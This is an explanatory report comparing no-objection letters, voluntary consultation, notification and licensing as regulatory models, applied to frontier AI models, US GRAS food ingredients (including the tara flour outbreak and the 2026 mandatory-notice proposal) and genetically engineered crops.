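# No-objection letters, voluntary consultation and licensing as ways to regulate frontier AI

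## What it means for a regulator not to object

Governments have several ways of keeping unsafe products off the market. The strictest is to bar a company from selling a product until a public authority has examined the evidence and given permission, as the United States does with new medicines and aircraft designs. The loosest is to let the company judge the safety of its own product, with the authority stepping in afterwards, if at all. Between these, the company may have to file a notice, or may ask the authority's opinion, or may seek a certificate from an outside body. The best answer it can get from the authority in these cases is often a letter in which officials say they have no questions. Legislators, AI companies and researchers disagree over which of these arrangements should apply to the most capable AI models.

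Suppose a company has developed a sealant for the inside of drinking-water pipes. It submits laboratory tests in which very little of the sealant dissolved into the water over twelve weeks, but nobody has tested it after ten years in a hot pipe. The regulator has 90 days to respond. On day 90, some of its reviewers think the twelve-week tests are good enough, while others want an ageing study that would take a year. They have no evidence of harm but cannot rule it out. What the company may do on day 91 depends on how the product is regulated.

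Under *self-certification*, a company may sell its product once it decides that the product meets the safety standard. The company never had to send the file, and the sealant may already be in people's pipes. The reviewers' disagreement has no effect until the regulator builds its own case and acts on it.

Under *notification*, a company must tell the regulator about its product, or in some schemes may choose to, but doesn't need permission to sell it. Some schemes add a waiting period. In the United States, for example, infant formula makers must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least 90 days before marketing a new formula, according to the FDA's consumer guide *Is It Really 'FDA Approved'?* The FDA does not approve the formula, but it can object. Under a rule like this, if the regulator can't decide within the 90 days, it has not objected, and the company may sell its product.

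*Voluntary consultation* means that a company chooses to show the regulator its safety evidence before sale. The company hopes for a *no-objection letter*, a statement that the regulator has no questions or objections at present. If it has no letter on day 91, it may still lawfully sell, although a water utility that wants to see the letter may refuse to buy.

With *third-party certification*, a body other than the maker or the state, such as a testing firm, checks the product or the maker's procedures and issues a certificate. The split among the regulator's staff matters much less here, because the testing firm makes the decision. The company can sell the sealant without a certificate unless the law requires one.

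Under *licensing*, also called affirmative approval, nobody may sell or use the product until the regulator approves it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license AI models, adds that the approval must be based on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. If the regulator has not decided by day 91, the sealant still cannot be sold or used, and that may remain true on day 300.

A legislature can write a licensing law so that the regulator's silence counts as consent after a deadline. The schedule *Approved regulators* (2022), part of the British rules on legal services, contains an example. A body that regulates lawyers must apply to a board before it changes its own rules, and if the board gives no notice within 28 days, the application counts as granted. The board can prevent this by giving notice that it is considering a refusal, but if it does nothing, the result is the same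 as under notification.

### Six questions

Names such as "notification" and "licence" therefore settle less than they seem to. Six questions settle more.

1. Must the maker tell the regulator? If not, the regulator may not know that the product exists.
2. Who produces the evidence? This is the *burden of proof*: either the maker must show that the product is safe, or the regulator must show that it is not.
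3. Who judges the evidence?
4. What happens by default? The *default* is what follows if the regulator has not decided when the time is up. The product goes ahead or it waits.
5. What does the regulator's letter, or its silence, mean in law?
6. What can the regulator do after release? *Post-market power* is the power to restrict, recall or ban a product already in use.

The table gives the typical answers; real schemes depart from them.

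| | Self-certification | Notification | Voluntary consultation | Third-party certification | Licensing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must the maker tell the regulator? | No | Usually | No | Not always; it must tell the certifier | Yes |
| Who produces the evidence? | Maker, for its own files | Maker, as far as the filing rules demand; beyond that, the regulator | Maker, as much as it chooses to show | Maker, sometimes with tests by the certifier | Maker |
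| Who judges it? | Maker | Maker first; the regulator may object | Maker; the regulator comments | Certifier | Regulator |
| What happens by default? | Product goes ahead | Product goes ahead after any waiting period | Product goes ahead | Product waits where the certificate is compulsory | Product waits, unless silence counts as consent |
| What does a letter or silence mean in law? | Silence means nothing | Silence lets the product proceed | A letter is an opinion; silence means nothing | The certificate counts, whatever the regulator thinks | A favourable letter is permission; silence is usually a bar |
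| What can the regulator do after release? | Whatever the statute allows; often its only tool | Whatever the statute allows | The same, whatever letter it sent | The same; the certifier may also withdraw its certificate | The same; it may also suspend the licence |

The burden of proof is easy to confuse with the default, which is whether a product can be sold while the regulator decides. A self-certifying company may bear the entire burden of proof, having to hold a full set of tests and produce them on demand, and still be free to sell its product in the meantime. Bhagwat (1999), in *Modes of Regulatory Enforcement and the Problem of Administrative Discretion*, described the default as a burden of inertia. Delay or inaction hurts the firm if it needs permission first, whereas an agency that can only punish violations afterwards has to overcome its own inertia. Bhagwat thought that requiring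 permission gave officials a great deal of power that neither courts nor their own superiors could easily check, and he urged Congress to be very cautious about granting it. But he also recognised that it can prevent irreversible harm and spare the agency some of the work of investigation.

A regulator's power over a product already on the market depends heavily on whether the maker had to notify it. Companies can market many dietary supplements in the United States without notifying the FDA, which then relies on inspections and reports of ill effects to find problems. For infant formula, the FDA already has a file and inspects every factory at least once a year, and a manufacturer must recall a deficient formula that endangers health.

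### "No objection", "safe" and "approved"

"No objection" describes what some officials thought, on a certain date, about the file in front of them. It differs from "safe", which is a claim about the product itself, and from "approved", which means the maker may now legally sell a product it could not sell before.

The officials may have no questions about the sealant because the tests are convincing, because the company left out a bad test, or because no reviewer thought of hot pipes. The letter would read the same in each case. It also leaves responsibility with the company, since the state has decided nothing. The FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions About GRAS* (2016), on food ingredients that companies regard as "generally recognized as safe", states that the agency's response to a company's notice "is not an approval".

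A regulator can also approve a product without finding it harmless. When the FDA approves a drug, it has determined that the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended use, but the drug may still have serious side effects. A company also needs the FDA's authorization to sell a new tobacco product, which is a form of licensing, yet the agency states that no tobacco product is safe. The authorization means that the applicant has met the legal requirements, under which the agency weighs risks and benefits for the population as a whole.

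Other official-sounding terms mean even less. Owners of medical-device factories must generally register with the FDA, and some sellers then advertise their devices as "FDA Registered". The FDA warns that such phrases may mislead buyers, because registration involves no judgement of the device.

### Voluntary systems that bind and licences that rest on trust

A company can feel unable to ignore a regulator even when it is legally free to do so. The fullest evidence of this concerns guidance, the officially non-binding advice that agencies publish about how they mean to apply the law. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, Parrillo (2019) interviewed 135 people in government, industry and non-governmental organisations across eight fields of US regulation. Firms often felt overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, especially where they needed the agency's permission for something.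 One former senior FDA official said that the way to get a product approved was to find out what the agency wants, then "do it and don't argue". In Parrillo's analysis, the pressure rises with the value of the permission, the firm's uncertainty about getting it, the cost of reapplying after a refusal, and the agency's freedom to delay.

Interviews cannot measure how common such pressure is, and Parrillo also found firms that felt little of it. Parrillo finds little bad faith among officials and traces the pressure to the structure of the statutes, so it can arise even when everyone in the agency sincerely regards the advice as optional.

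The same reasoning extends to voluntary consultation whenever the agency controls something else that the company needs. If the sealant company also makes a water filter that requires a licence from the same regulator, it has good reason to cooperate on the sealant. *Governance by the Backdoor*, a law-review article on the FDA, describes the agency using its licensing and enforcement powers to make threats and offers that usually secure "voluntary" compliance. The article objects that the agency then avoids the procedures it would have to follow to impose the same demand openly. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, similarly calls the US government's formally voluntary framework for frontier AI models a de facto licensing system.

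A formal licence seldom means that the state has tested the product. FDA experts evaluate the results of manufacturers' own laboratory, animal and human tests, though the agency does test batches of certain biological products itself. Reviewers can demand more data and inspectors can visit, but neither can easily discover a failed test that nobody recorded. Parrillo cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the point that a regulator short of resources and unsure of the facts has to rely partly on trust, so a firm's reputation counts. A licence for the sealant, granted on day 400, could rest on the same twelve-week tests as the company's own decision to sell, but a second reader with the power to refuse would have reviewed them.

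### Frontier models and safety cases

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. A model can lose this status when stronger ones appear, even if it has not changed. Two features set frontier models apart from a product such as pipe sealant. First, the same model can write software, answer medical questions and look for security holes in computer systems, so a reviewer lacks the single "intended use" that most product law starts from. Second, a model consists of a file of numbers, called its weights. *Certified Safe* points out that anyone who obtains this file is, for practical purposes, in the same position as if they had trained the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the British House of Commons by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee,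 notes that such models are difficult to control after release.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other industries adopted it later. Unlike a set of test results, a safety case has to connect the evidence to the claim. One for the sealant would have to explain why twelve weeks in a laboratory support a claim about decades in a wall, or admit that they do not. Engineers are supposed to start writing the safety case when they start the design and keep it current until they retire the system. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a badly done safety case that has become a rubber-stamping exercise. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer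 to safety cases in their published safety policies. A company can write one for its own managers or for a licensing authority, so the existence of a safety case doesn't determine who judges it or what happens if the judge is slow.

### The dispute over AI

*Certified Safe* argues for licensing on several grounds. It argues that competition rewards developers who skimp on safety, that developers collect most of the gains from a model while everybody bears the risks, and that they know far more about the model than the government does. It adds that few firms can afford to train a frontier model, which keeps the number of applications small. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also wants licensing and would require developers to prove that a model is fit for release. Bhagwat's exception for harm that nobody can undo is directly relevant to published weights,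 since a regulator can order a company to stop distributing a file but cannot retrieve the copies. It is less relevant to a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) accordingly treats training, the release of weights and paid access through the developer's servers as separate points at which a regulator could require approval.

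Opponents answer that the default itself would cause harm. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* observes that models often last only 10 to 15 months, so a review that would be quick for a drug could take up much of a model's useful life, delaying every harmless use along with the dangerous ones. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that whichever administration controls the review process will use it politically. It prefers voluntary testing, which would need no new law, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests AI models, a few weeks before release.

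The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models since 2023 with the voluntary cooperation of the companies that develop them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee values the institute's work highly, but found that this cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. A company could therefore release a model even if every reviewer wanted another study first.

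Some proposals combine several approaches. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification on top of a legal minimum, and notes that the leading companies already produce much of the necessary evidence. It concedes that a certificate may change little if buyers do not care about it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a sequence for large training runs in which companies would first notify the government, later submit a structured safety argument, and perhaps eventually need prior approval as the risks grow.

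All of these schemes lack an agreed standard of safety. In criticizing the US reviews, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody knows what would make a model safe enough to release. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major framework for AI regulation puts a number on "acceptable risk". It proposes that an authority set a maximum probability of failure and the range of conditions to which it applies, and that the developer then run statistical tests against that limit. The method worked in a case study of automatic emergency braking, where failure is easy to define, but the paper leaves general-purpose models as an open problem. Cato uses the missing standard as an argument against government vetting, but a company that certifies itself also has no definite standard to meet. Until experts find one, licensing can keep a safe model off the market,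 and self-certification can let a dangerous one onto it.

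## Food ingredients: companies that decide for themselves what is safe

US food law has defined safety for decades, but it lets companies decide for themselves whether many ingredients meet that definition. This began as an exception to a licensing system. In 1958 Congress passed the Food Additives Amendment, which barred companies from selling a food additive until the FDA had issued a regulation setting out the conditions for its safe use. The FDA could consider only whether an additive was safe, not whether it was useful, according to *Secret Ingredients*, an article in the journal *Environmental Health Perspectives*. But Congress excluded from the definition of "food additive" any substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe for its intended use. Companies need no permission to sell these "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS, substances.

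*Whose Burden Is It Anyway?*, an article on food safety law, recounts that the legislators had salt, pepper, sugar and vinegar in mind. There was little point in making food makers wait for a ruling on such familiar ingredients. But the wording they chose was much wider, and it covers new ingredients as well as old ones, provided that experts agree they are safe.

### What the exemption requires

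The test has two parts. There must be evidence that the substance is safe when used as intended, and qualified experts must generally accept that the evidence shows this.

Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini (2023) explain in *Out of balance* that the FDA's regulations require competent scientists to be reasonably certain that the intended use of a substance does no harm. Whoever makes the judgement must consider how much of the substance people are likely to consume, the combined effect of related substances in the diet, and an adequate margin of safety. The law firm Steptoe notes in *US Food and Drug Administration Publishes Proposed Rule* that this judgement requires the same evidence as the approval of a food additive.

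The substance's safety must also be generally recognised. Experts cannot recognise the safety of something they have no data on, so the crucial evidence has to be public. A company could submit an excellent but confidential toxicity study to the FDA in a food additive petition, but it could not base a GRAS conclusion on that study. On paper, this makes the exemption harder to satisfy than the licensing rule it exempts companies from. The requirements are looser mainly for substances in common use in food before 1958, where long experience can replace scientific studies.

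A substance is GRAS only for particular uses. Caffeine has long been used in cola, but in 2010 the FDA acted against alcoholic drinks with added caffeine, whose makers had claimed that this use was also GRAS.

The statute requires experts to agree that an ingredient is safe but does not specify who determines whether they agree. The FDA has interpreted it as allowing manufacturers to decide for themselves and keep the decision private. A company's decision is not legally final. If the company is wrong, its ingredient is an unapproved food additive, and any food containing it is "adulterated" and illegal to sell. To act against such an ingredient, however, the FDA must first learn that it exists, then find out how companies use it, then show that the experts do not agree or that the evidence is insufficient.

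### From affirmation to voluntary notices

In the decade after 1958, manufacturers routinely asked the FDA for opinion letters, hoping it would add their ingredients to its published list of GRAS substances. The agency later began a systematic review of such substances with help from a committee of outside scientists. *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?* reports that the review covered only slightly more than 400 substances before the FDA abandoned it.

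Companies could also ask the FDA to "affirm" that a use was GRAS. To do so, the agency reached its own conclusion and wrote it into a regulation. This took a lot of work, even though the company was already free to sell the ingredient. In 1997 the FDA announced that it "could no longer devote substantial resources" to affirmation, according to the trade publication Grocery Dive. In *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (1997), the agency proposed to replace affirmation with voluntary notices. A company would send the FDA its conclusion and reasons, and the FDA would reply with any objection.

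The agency began taking notices under this proposal in 1998 and ran the system on that basis for 18 years. It invited more comments in December 2010 and then issued the final rule, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2016), which took effect in October 2016.

The change altered what a favourable reply meant. Under the old procedure, a company received the FDA's own determination of whether a use was GRAS. In 2001, for example, the FDA told companies that wanted to add two fatty-acid oils to infant formula that it had no questions about their conclusion, but that it had not "made its own determination" of whether the use was GRAS. *Regulating fatty acids in infant formula* quotes the letter.

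Neltner and colleagues estimated in 2011 who had made the safety decisions for all the substances then allowed in American food. Their chart, which *Environmental Health Perspectives* reprinted in an *Erratum* (2013), covers 10,787 substances, of which 4,646 were GRAS. The FDA had made the decision for 944 of the GRAS substances, about a fifth. An expert panel of the flavour industry's trade association had decided on 2,702, and individual manufacturers on the remaining 1,000.

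That last figure is a rough estimate, because nobody can count decisions that companies don't disclose. Fifteen years later, in 2026, the FDA still put the number at "1,000 or more", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification Requirement* (2026).

### How a notice works

A company that chooses to notify the FDA begins by gathering evidence about what the substance is, how the company makes it, how much people will eat, and what toxicity studies found. Many companies also hire a small panel of scientists to confirm that experts would regard the use as safe. The law does not require a panel, but a company may present the panel's views as a sample of wider scientific opinion.

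The FDA checks whether the submission is complete enough to file as a notice. It then has 180 days from filing to respond, which it may extend once by 90 days. Its reviewers send the company questions, usually about manufacturing, exposure or toxicity tests. An analysis of filings between 1998 and 2005, cited by Grocery Dive, found that the process commonly took five months or more.

The evaluation can end in three ways. If the company's answers satisfy the reviewers, the FDA sends a letter saying it has "no questions" about the company's conclusion. If they do not, the FDA may write that the notice does not provide a sufficient basis for the conclusion. The company can also ask the FDA to stop, in which case the agency sends a "cease to evaluate" letter that records the company's request and gives no verdict.

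A company that withdraws in this way may go on selling the ingredient, because its right to sell comes from the exemption and not from the notice. The exemption applies if experts generally recognise the use as safe, and does not depend on the FDA's opinion. Ending the voluntary evaluation returns the company to the legal position it held before it wrote to the agency, and a reviewer's unanswered question is not a finding that the ingredient is unsafe.

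Withdrawal is also sensible for a company that expects an unfavourable letter. If reviewers ask on day 150 why liver weights rose in one group of rats, the company can run another study, wait for a letter that its customers will read, or withdraw. Some companies withdraw to do the extra study and file again. Others may sell the ingredient anyway, and the letter that closes the review looks the same in both cases.

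An unfavourable letter puts the FDA's view on record but does not ban the ingredient. The company will find it much harder to argue later that experts agree the ingredient is safe, and food manufacturers can choose another supplier much more easily.

### Who makes the safety judgement

The company pays whoever judges its ingredient's safety. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA develop a strategy to limit conflicts of interest in GRAS decisions, including by issuing guidance to companies and requiring information about the independence of panel members. In 2013 Neltner and colleagues examined who had made the safety judgements in 451 notices and concluded that financial conflicts of interest were ubiquitous.

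The FDA published draft guidance on expert panels in 2017 and a final version, still non-binding, in 2022. It advised companies to vet panel members, convene a fresh panel for each ingredient, and keep organisers off their own panels. Matouskova and colleagues then checked whether anything had changed. For 403 notices that the FDA had filed and finished evaluating between 2015 and 2020, they recorded who had made each judgement and who had served on the panels.

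Companies had relied on an expert panel in 57% of the notices. In 30%, one of the company's own employees made the judgement, and in 13%, an employee of a consulting firm that the company had hired made it. The panels had about three members each, and the same seven people filled 46% of the 732 seats over the six years. Two of these seven served together 28 times. A managing partner at one consulting firm regularly sat on panels that the firm had organised. The researchers saw no difference between panels from before and after the draft guidance, and judged that none of the later panels had followed it.

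These figures show that companies draw on a small circle of people with an interest in being hired again, but not that the circle got the science wrong, since the researchers did not re-examine any ingredient. Companies might return to the same toxicologists because these toxicologists know the rules and work quickly. The researchers doubt that so few qualified people are available, but they did not test this. The later study is also not fully independent of the earlier one, as Neltner and Maffini worked on both, and Neltner was then at the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns on food chemicals.

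The sample probably makes the system look better than it is, because all 403 notices came from companies that had volunteered to show their reasoning to the FDA. Nobody has comparable figures for ingredients whose makers did not notify the agency, and there is little reason to expect more independence where no official would read the file.

### Tara flour

Tara flour is a protein-rich powder made from the seeds of a Peruvian tree. In spring 2022 Daily Harvest, an American meal-delivery company, used it in a frozen dish of lentils and leeks. By June customers were falling ill with stomach pain and liver damage, and the company recalled the dish. The FDA received roughly 400 reports of illness. Vohnoutka (2026), in *FDA Wants More Information From Food Makers On New Food Chemicals*, reports that at least 130 people went to hospital.

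Daily Harvest identified tara flour as the likely cause. The FDA had never received a notice about the ingredient, and no company had asked for a meeting about one. The most detailed chronology is in *FDA's New GRAS Rule Cites Tara Flour* (2026) by Marler Clark, a law firm that represented 339 of the victims and so has an interest in how people see the case. The firm says nearly forty of its clients lost a gallbladder. The flour had passed from a mill in Peru to an importer in Colorado and then to a manufacturer in Minnesota. US law already required the importer to verify the safety of what its foreign supplier sent.

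It is not clear that any company ever concluded that tara flour was GRAS, though lawyers often describe the case as one in which a company reached that conclusion wrongly. When the FDA asked for records of a GRAS conclusion, it received none. When companies have no duty to file, regulators and often the businesses that buy from them cannot tell a company with a thin safety file from one with no file at all.

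The FDA reached its own conclusion on 10 April 2024, almost 22 months after the recall, and published it in May. It found that people had not commonly eaten tara flour before 1958 and that the available toxicity evidence was not enough to show that its use was safe. The flour was therefore an unapproved food additive, and inspectors began to look for it at ports. Canada had told businesses to stop selling it in September 2023.

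In 2024 the FDA stated that it had "found no evidence that tara flour caused the outbreak", as the trade site Ingredients Network reports. The agency didn't need such evidence to act against the flour. Once it had taken up the case, the law required only that safety had not been shown, which is the same burden of proof that an applicant faces under licensing. The food system's weakness was that the flour could stay on the market by default until somebody took up the case, and the FDA did so in response to several hundred illnesses.

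A licensing rule might not have kept tara flour out of food. US law already required approval for any ingredient that was not GRAS, and tara flour was not. Without the GRAS exemption, the breach would have been easier to see, because a buyer could have looked for an approval and found none. But a licence requirement also depends on somebody checking that companies comply. Canada requires a safety assessment before a novel food goes on sale, yet according to Marler Clark, a smoothie containing tara flour reached customers there as well as in the United States.

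### The case for letting companies decide

The best argument for the system is that the FDA has few people to review ingredients. It completed 403 notices between 2015 and 2020, or about 67 a year. At that pace, it would need roughly 15 years to review 1,000 undisclosed ingredients, even if it took no new notices. The attempt to review GRAS substances after 1958 ended in a backlog. If the FDA had to approve every minor new use of a familiar starch or enzyme, it would have less time for unfamiliar ingredients, and companies would wait longer for both.

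The cost to companies is also low, which matters most to small ones. Companies can still go to the FDA when its opinion is worth the trouble. The agency has filed more than 1,200 voluntary notices since 1998. Large food manufacturers often want to see a "no questions" letter before they will buy an ingredient, which puts some market pressure on suppliers to notify the agency.

There are also few proven cases of mass harm, even though the voluntary system has allowed thousands of ingredients into the food of more than 300 million people since 1958. Arnold & Porter give three examples of incidents that exposed the system's risks, involving tara flour, caffeinated alcoholic drinks, and foods containing delta-8 THC, an intoxicating compound related to the main one in cannabis.

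It is hard to know how reassuring the lack of known harm is, because we would expect it if the ingredients were safe but also if some of them did slow damage that nobody was in a position to detect. The tara flour illnesses were easier to trace than most because they were sudden and unusual, and most of the known victims had eaten the same dish from a company that delivered to their homes. An ingredient in forty brands of snack that slightly raised the risk of kidney disease over twenty years would be much harder to trace. Researchers who suspected it would need to know which foods contained it and since when, and they might have no way to find out if the ingredient was undisclosed. In a passage quoted in AgFunderNews' *GRAS overhaul*, the FDA itself acknowledges that it may learn of an unsafe additive "only after a public health concern emerges".

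### The 2021 ruling

The Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, sued to overturn the 2016 rule. JD Supra's *A New Recipe for GRAS?* reports that a federal district court in New York upheld the rule on 30 September 2021, holding that the food law can reasonably be read to permit a voluntary system.

The court decided that the FDA's reading of the law was permissible, not that the law forbids a compulsory system. At the time, federal courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. A court that reconsidered the question might still allow voluntary notices, but it could not rely on deference to the FDA. The change also makes it harder for the FDA to defend a new reading of the law, such as the one it had by 2026.

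### The proposal to make notices compulsory

In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore a rule that would require companies to disclose their GRAS conclusions. The agency published its proposal, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), on 11 August 2026. It would require anyone who markets a substance as GRAS to send the FDA a notice explaining why it qualifies. The requirement would cover existing as well as new ingredients, with exceptions for those the FDA has already considered, such as ingredients with a "no questions" letter and crops that have been through its separate consultation process.

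Hahn, Fawell and Hannah (2026), lawyers who analysed the FDA's proposal in *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notification requirement*, point out that a company could start selling a new substance before sending the notice and keep selling it throughout the evaluation. An official who briefed reporters on the plan stressed that it "does not establish a pre-market review program", according to Food Politics' *GRAS reporters call transcript*.

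After receiving a submission, the FDA would have 45 days to check that it was complete and decide whether to file it as a notice. A company would meet its duty only when the FDA filed the notice. The agency would then have 180 days to evaluate the notice's content, with up to two extensions of 90 days each, for a maximum of 360 days. Notices and replies would go into a public database, except for confidential material. A company that relied on confidential safety data would have to explain how experts could generally recognise a substance as safe without seeing that data.

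The three possible replies would remain, but they would have new consequences.

| The FDA's reply | What it means | Does it stop sales? | Would the company have met the proposed duty to notify? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "No questions" | The FDA does not question the company's conclusion | No | Yes |
| Insufficient basis | The notice does not show that the use is GRAS | Not by itself, but the FDA may treat the substance as an unapproved additive | Yes |
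| Evaluation ended at the company's request | The FDA has reached no conclusion | No | No |

A company could therefore no longer satisfy the rules by filing a notice and withdrawing it when the questions became awkward. Oddly, it would still comply if it left the notice in place and received an unfavourable reply.

The proposal sets no separate penalty for failing to notify the FDA. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), reads it to mean that a missing notice would not in itself make a food adulterated. The FDA would take the failure into account when choosing which substances to review after they reach the market. For a company with a doubtful ingredient, that may be a smaller risk than publishing its safety evidence. Arnold & Porter point out that if a company did notify the FDA, an adverse reply would become public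 while its product was already on the shelves, whereas today a company can avoid any public record by not writing to the FDA.

For one year after the rule took effect, companies could use a simpler process for ingredients already on sale. A company would submit its name and address, the substance's name and use, and proof that the substance was already on the market, but would not have to submit any safety evidence. The FDA would then add the substance to a public list. A listing would not mean that anyone had reviewed the substance, and the FDA could later demand a full notice or a petition for approval. Substances that had received an unfavourable letter would be excluded, but those whose makers had withdrawn an earlier notice would be eligible if the old file number was supplied.

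The lighter route makes sense because full notices for 1,000 existing ingredients would overwhelm the FDA's reviewers. The number could be higher, since Hahn and colleagues note that the proposal does not expressly exempt substances that the flavour industry's own panel has judged to be GRAS, of which there were 2,702 in the 2011 estimate. In *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule*, the law firm Kelley Drye doubts that the agency has enough staff even for the lighter route, and warns of a backlog. The FDA estimates that the rule would cost a total of about $90 million over ten years, with a range of $35 million to $210 million.

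But the same route gives the FDA only a list of names where it most lacks evidence. In an August 2026 statement, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, welcomed the proposal as an important step but objected that regulators still would not have the full picture of the chemicals already in food. Marler Clark also supports the rule but argues that it would not have prevented the tara flour illnesses, because the dish would still have shipped in April and people would still have fallen ill in June, with a notice perhaps arriving in between. The firm calls the rule "progress, not prevention" and wants notices to be required before sale, a stated penalty for companies that don't send them, and money for more reviewers.

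That criticism is fair but incomplete, because a duty to notify could also affect what a company does before it sells an ingredient. Someone would have to write down why the ingredient is safe, and a manufacturer could refuse to buy from a supplier with no entry in the database. It is impossible to know whether either would have happened with tara flour. The importer's existing duty to verify its supplier had the same purpose, but it did not prevent the illnesses.

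The proposal may not survive in court. In 2016 the FDA itself wrote that it lacked "express statutory authority to require companies to submit GRAS notices" (quoted by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory in *Self-GRAS No More?*, 2026). It now relies on provisions that let it issue food additive regulations on its own initiative and make rules to enforce the food law efficiently. The argument is that the FDA cannot review a substance it has never heard of, so its power to review implies a power to require notice. Food Safety Magazine (2026) sees problems with this argument because of *Loper Bright* and because the agency defended the voluntary system in the 2021 case. It also notes that the FDA has often been slow to act on ingredients it did know about, which more notices would not fix.

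The comment period closes on 9 December 2026. At a webinar on 15 October, officials presented the rule as a way to see the food supply more clearly while keeping the exemption from approval, according to Sherman (2026) in *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*. If the agency adopts the rule unchanged, it will take effect 60 days after publication, and companies will have another 18 months to comply. Marler Clark expects the first compulsory notices in 2029 at the earliest.

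New York's legislature moved faster, passing a bill in the spring of 2026 that would have made companies tell the state about any GRAS ingredients they had not disclosed and provide evidence that they are safe. Under the federal proposal's lighter route, companies could keep that evidence to themselves. The bill would also have banned three additives. It passed the Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 106 to 32, according to Daily Intake's *New York Assembly Passes GRAS Bill* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November, according to Post-Journal's *Hochul vetoes food additive, ingredient disclosure bill* (2026).

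Congress could remove the doubt about the FDA's authority by passing a law. One Senate bill, S. 3122, would give the agency 180 days after receiving a notice to decide whether a substance belongs on an official GRAS list. If the FDA did not respond in time, the substance would go on the list automatically, the National Law Review reports. At present, an ingredient's status remains as uncertain as before if the FDA does not respond. JD Supra's *Reforming GRAS* points out that the bill provides no extra funding, so many deadlines would probably pass before the FDA could review the submissions properly. The agency would then be listing those substances as safe without a proper review.

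## Genetically engineered crops: voluntary consultation with the FDA

Plant breeders have long sold new varieties of tomato or wheat without asking the FDA for approval. By the early 1990s, companies were also moving genes into crops from bacteria, viruses and unrelated plants, and they wanted to know whether food from these crops would need approval. In its *Statement of Policy* (1992), the FDA said that most of it would not.

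Under this policy, the FDA judges food from a new plant variety by its properties and intended use, however it was developed. A potato with a dangerous amount of a natural toxin is illegal to sell whether a breeder crossed two plants or an engineer inserted a gene. The FDA applied the GRAS exemption by presuming that inserted DNA was safe to eat, since nearly all food contains DNA. It presumed the same of the protein, fat or carbohydrate that the new gene causes the plant to produce, provided that people already eat something similar. A substance that differs significantly from anything in current food may need approval as a food additive. In 1994, for example, the FDA approved a bacterial protein that Calgene had used in developing the Flavr Savr, a slow-ripening tomato. For everything else, the agency relied mainly on its power to act against unsafe food already on the market.

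The FDA wrote in the policy that "it is the food producer who is responsible for assuring safety". Jacobson (1999), in *Meeting on the Safety and Labeling of Genetically Modified Organisms*, contrasted this with a Monsanto spokesman's remark to a reporter that "assuring its safety is the FDA's job". Monsanto was then a leading developer of engineered crops. A shopper might have assumed that the FDA vouched for the food's safety, although the FDA considered that Monsanto's responsibility.

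### From the first meeting to the letter

The policy encouraged developers to consult the FDA before selling a new crop, and the FDA (1997) later described the procedure in non-binding guidance. A developer can start years before it has anything to sell. It contacts the agency, an official opens a file, and the developer's scientists usually meet the reviewers for an hour or two to discuss which tests the crop is likely to need. A developer that knows the process well may skip this stage. The review team normally includes a molecular biologist, a chemist, a toxicologist and an animal nutritionist.

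The final consultation begins when the developer thinks it has enough evidence. The developer sends the FDA a summary of which genes it inserted, where they came from, what proteins they produce and in what amounts, whether those proteins might be toxic or cause allergies, and how the food compares with ordinary varieties. The official in charge gives the summary to the team within ten days and asks within four weeks whether anything is missing. The FDA may then request more information or another meeting. The guidance sets no deadline for the final answer. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *FDA Under Trump Should Continue Streamlining Regulations for New Plant Varieties*, which argues for faster reviews, reviews of most new varieties often take more than a year.

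FDA reviewers look for unresolved problems that would make the agency take legal action if the crop went on sale, such as a new allergen, a higher level of a natural toxin or the loss of an important nutrient. They do not try to establish for themselves that the food is safe, and the FDA's guidance states that the agency "does not conduct a comprehensive scientific review" of the developer's data.

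If they find none, the FDA writes to the developer that it has "no further questions at this time". It adds that the company has a "continuing responsibility to ensure that foods marketed by the firm are safe", as quoted in the American Seed Trade Association's *Navigating FDA Pre-Market Meetings* (2025).

Like the FDA's replies to GRAS notices, the letter is not a finding of safety, and the agency can still act if new evidence appears or the summary proves wrong. The developer concludes that the crop needs no approval, and the FDA only records its "understanding" that the developer has done so. But a buyer can learn from the letter that a team of specialists looked at the company's case and saw no reason to stop the crop, and the FDA would find it awkward to reverse itself without new evidence.

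### Comparing a crop with its parent

Toxicologists can test a food additive by feeding rats far more of it than any person would eat, but this doesn't work for maize, because rats can eat only so much of it and a diet of little else would make them ill even if the maize were safe. Developers therefore grow the engineered crop and its conventional parent and measure the nutrients and known natural toxins in both. If the amounts match, or fall within the range for varieties people already eat, the developer treats the bulk of the food as no more dangerous than the parent. Regulators call this "substantial equivalence".

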